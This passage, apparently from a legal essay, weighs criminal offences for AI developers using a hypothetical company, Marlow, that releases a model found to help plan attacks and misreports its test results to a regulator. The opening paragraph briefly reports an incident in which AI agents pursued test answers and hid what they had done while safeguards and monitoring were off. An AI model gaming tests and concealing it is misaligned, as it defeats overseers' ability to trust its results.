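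Applied to the Hugging Face incident, the first two tests would identify agents that pursued the test answers and tried to hide what they had done. The third would trace the incident to OpenAI's staff, who had switched off safeguards and had not run their monitoring software. The third test is the most useful for a criminal case, because an agent's persistence reveals little about what an engineer wanted, and dividing responsibility by percentage suits compensation better than a verdict of guilty or not guilty.

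The third approach is to write Bant's systems-based fault into a statute. Suppose Marlow's safety team recommends delaying five releases in a row, and each time the company overrules it, pays a launch bonus and leaves the procedure unchanged. A jury could conclude that Marlow's system for releasing models was reckless even if a different committee made each decision. This approach would help prosecutors with large companies, where no single manager may know enough to be reckless. It would help less with a single bad release, because one decision is weak evidence of a system. It also would not make any individual guilty.

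### Four offences applied to one case

On 2 March, a tester at Marlow finds that its new model helps to plan an attack in 12% of long test conversations. The head of safety writes a memo asking for six weeks to fix this. The chief executive reads it and refuses. On 9 March, the policy director, who has also read the memo, tells the regulator that the new model refuses more than 99% of such requests in tests, but that figure comes from an older model. Marlow releases the new model the next day and never reports the 12% finding. In June, a user kills two people after the model helps him plan the attack.

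Marlow has registered its chief operating officer as the person responsible for model safety. The product team never showed him the result.

Under an offence of knowingly making a false safety statement, the policy director is guilty. The prosecutor needs the statement, the test result and proof that the director had read the memo. The director might say that she copied the wrong figure by mistake, but juries often decide whether someone lied or made a mistake. Marlow is also guilty under American vicarious liability. The chief executive is not guilty unless he knew what the director was going to tell the regulator.

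A second offence might require developers to report a serious safeguard failure within 15 days and punish anyone who knowingly decides not to. Marlow's time runs out on 17 March. The company is guilty, and so is the chief executive if emails show that he knew about the duty and decided not to report the failure. A badly drafted version could cover every employee who knew about the failure and did not report it, which would make the tester and the head of safety guilty even though they raised the alarm.

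Reckless release is harder to prove. The memo shows that the chief executive knew about the risk, but the prosecutor must also prove that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. Suppose Marlow has 20 million users and one in a million asks for help with an attack each year. With a failure rate of 12%, two or three of those 20 people would get help. The prosecution would argue that preventing this justified a six-week delay. The defence would dispute the one-in-a-million figure, argue that the users might have found the same information elsewhere, and describe what everyone else would lose by waiting. The jury could convict both the chief executive and Marlow, or acquit both.

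Finally, suppose the named officer is guilty whenever the company releases a model that fails a fixed standard, such as refusing 99% of requests in an official test. The only evidence the prosecutor needs is the register and the failed test. The chief operating officer is convicted, though he knew the least, and the chief executive commits no offence under this rule.

None of the four offences requires proof that the model caused the two deaths, though a legislature could increase the sentence when a prosecutor proves that it did. The results change if Marlow's managers knew less:

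| Offence | Chief executive and policy director read the memo | Memo never leaves the safety team | Marlow never tests the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False safety statement | Policy director and Marlow | Nobody, if the policy director believed the figure | Policy director and Marlow, if she knew there had been no test |
| Failure to report | Chief executive and Marlow, if he knew the duty and chose silence | Head of safety and Marlow, if she knew the duty and chose silence | Nobody |
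| Reckless release | Possibly chief executive and Marlow | Probably nobody | Nobody, unless someone already understood the danger |
| Strict liability of named officer | Chief operating officer | Chief operating officer | Chief operating officer, once someone else runs the official test |

The main weakness of the first three offences, shown in the last column, is that a company can often avoid them by not testing. Strict liability covers that case but may punish someone who did nothing wrong. A due diligence defence would make it fairer. The chief operating officer would be acquitted if he had demanded the results and the product team had given him false ones, but convicted if he had never asked. Another solution is to make it a crime to release a model without a required test.
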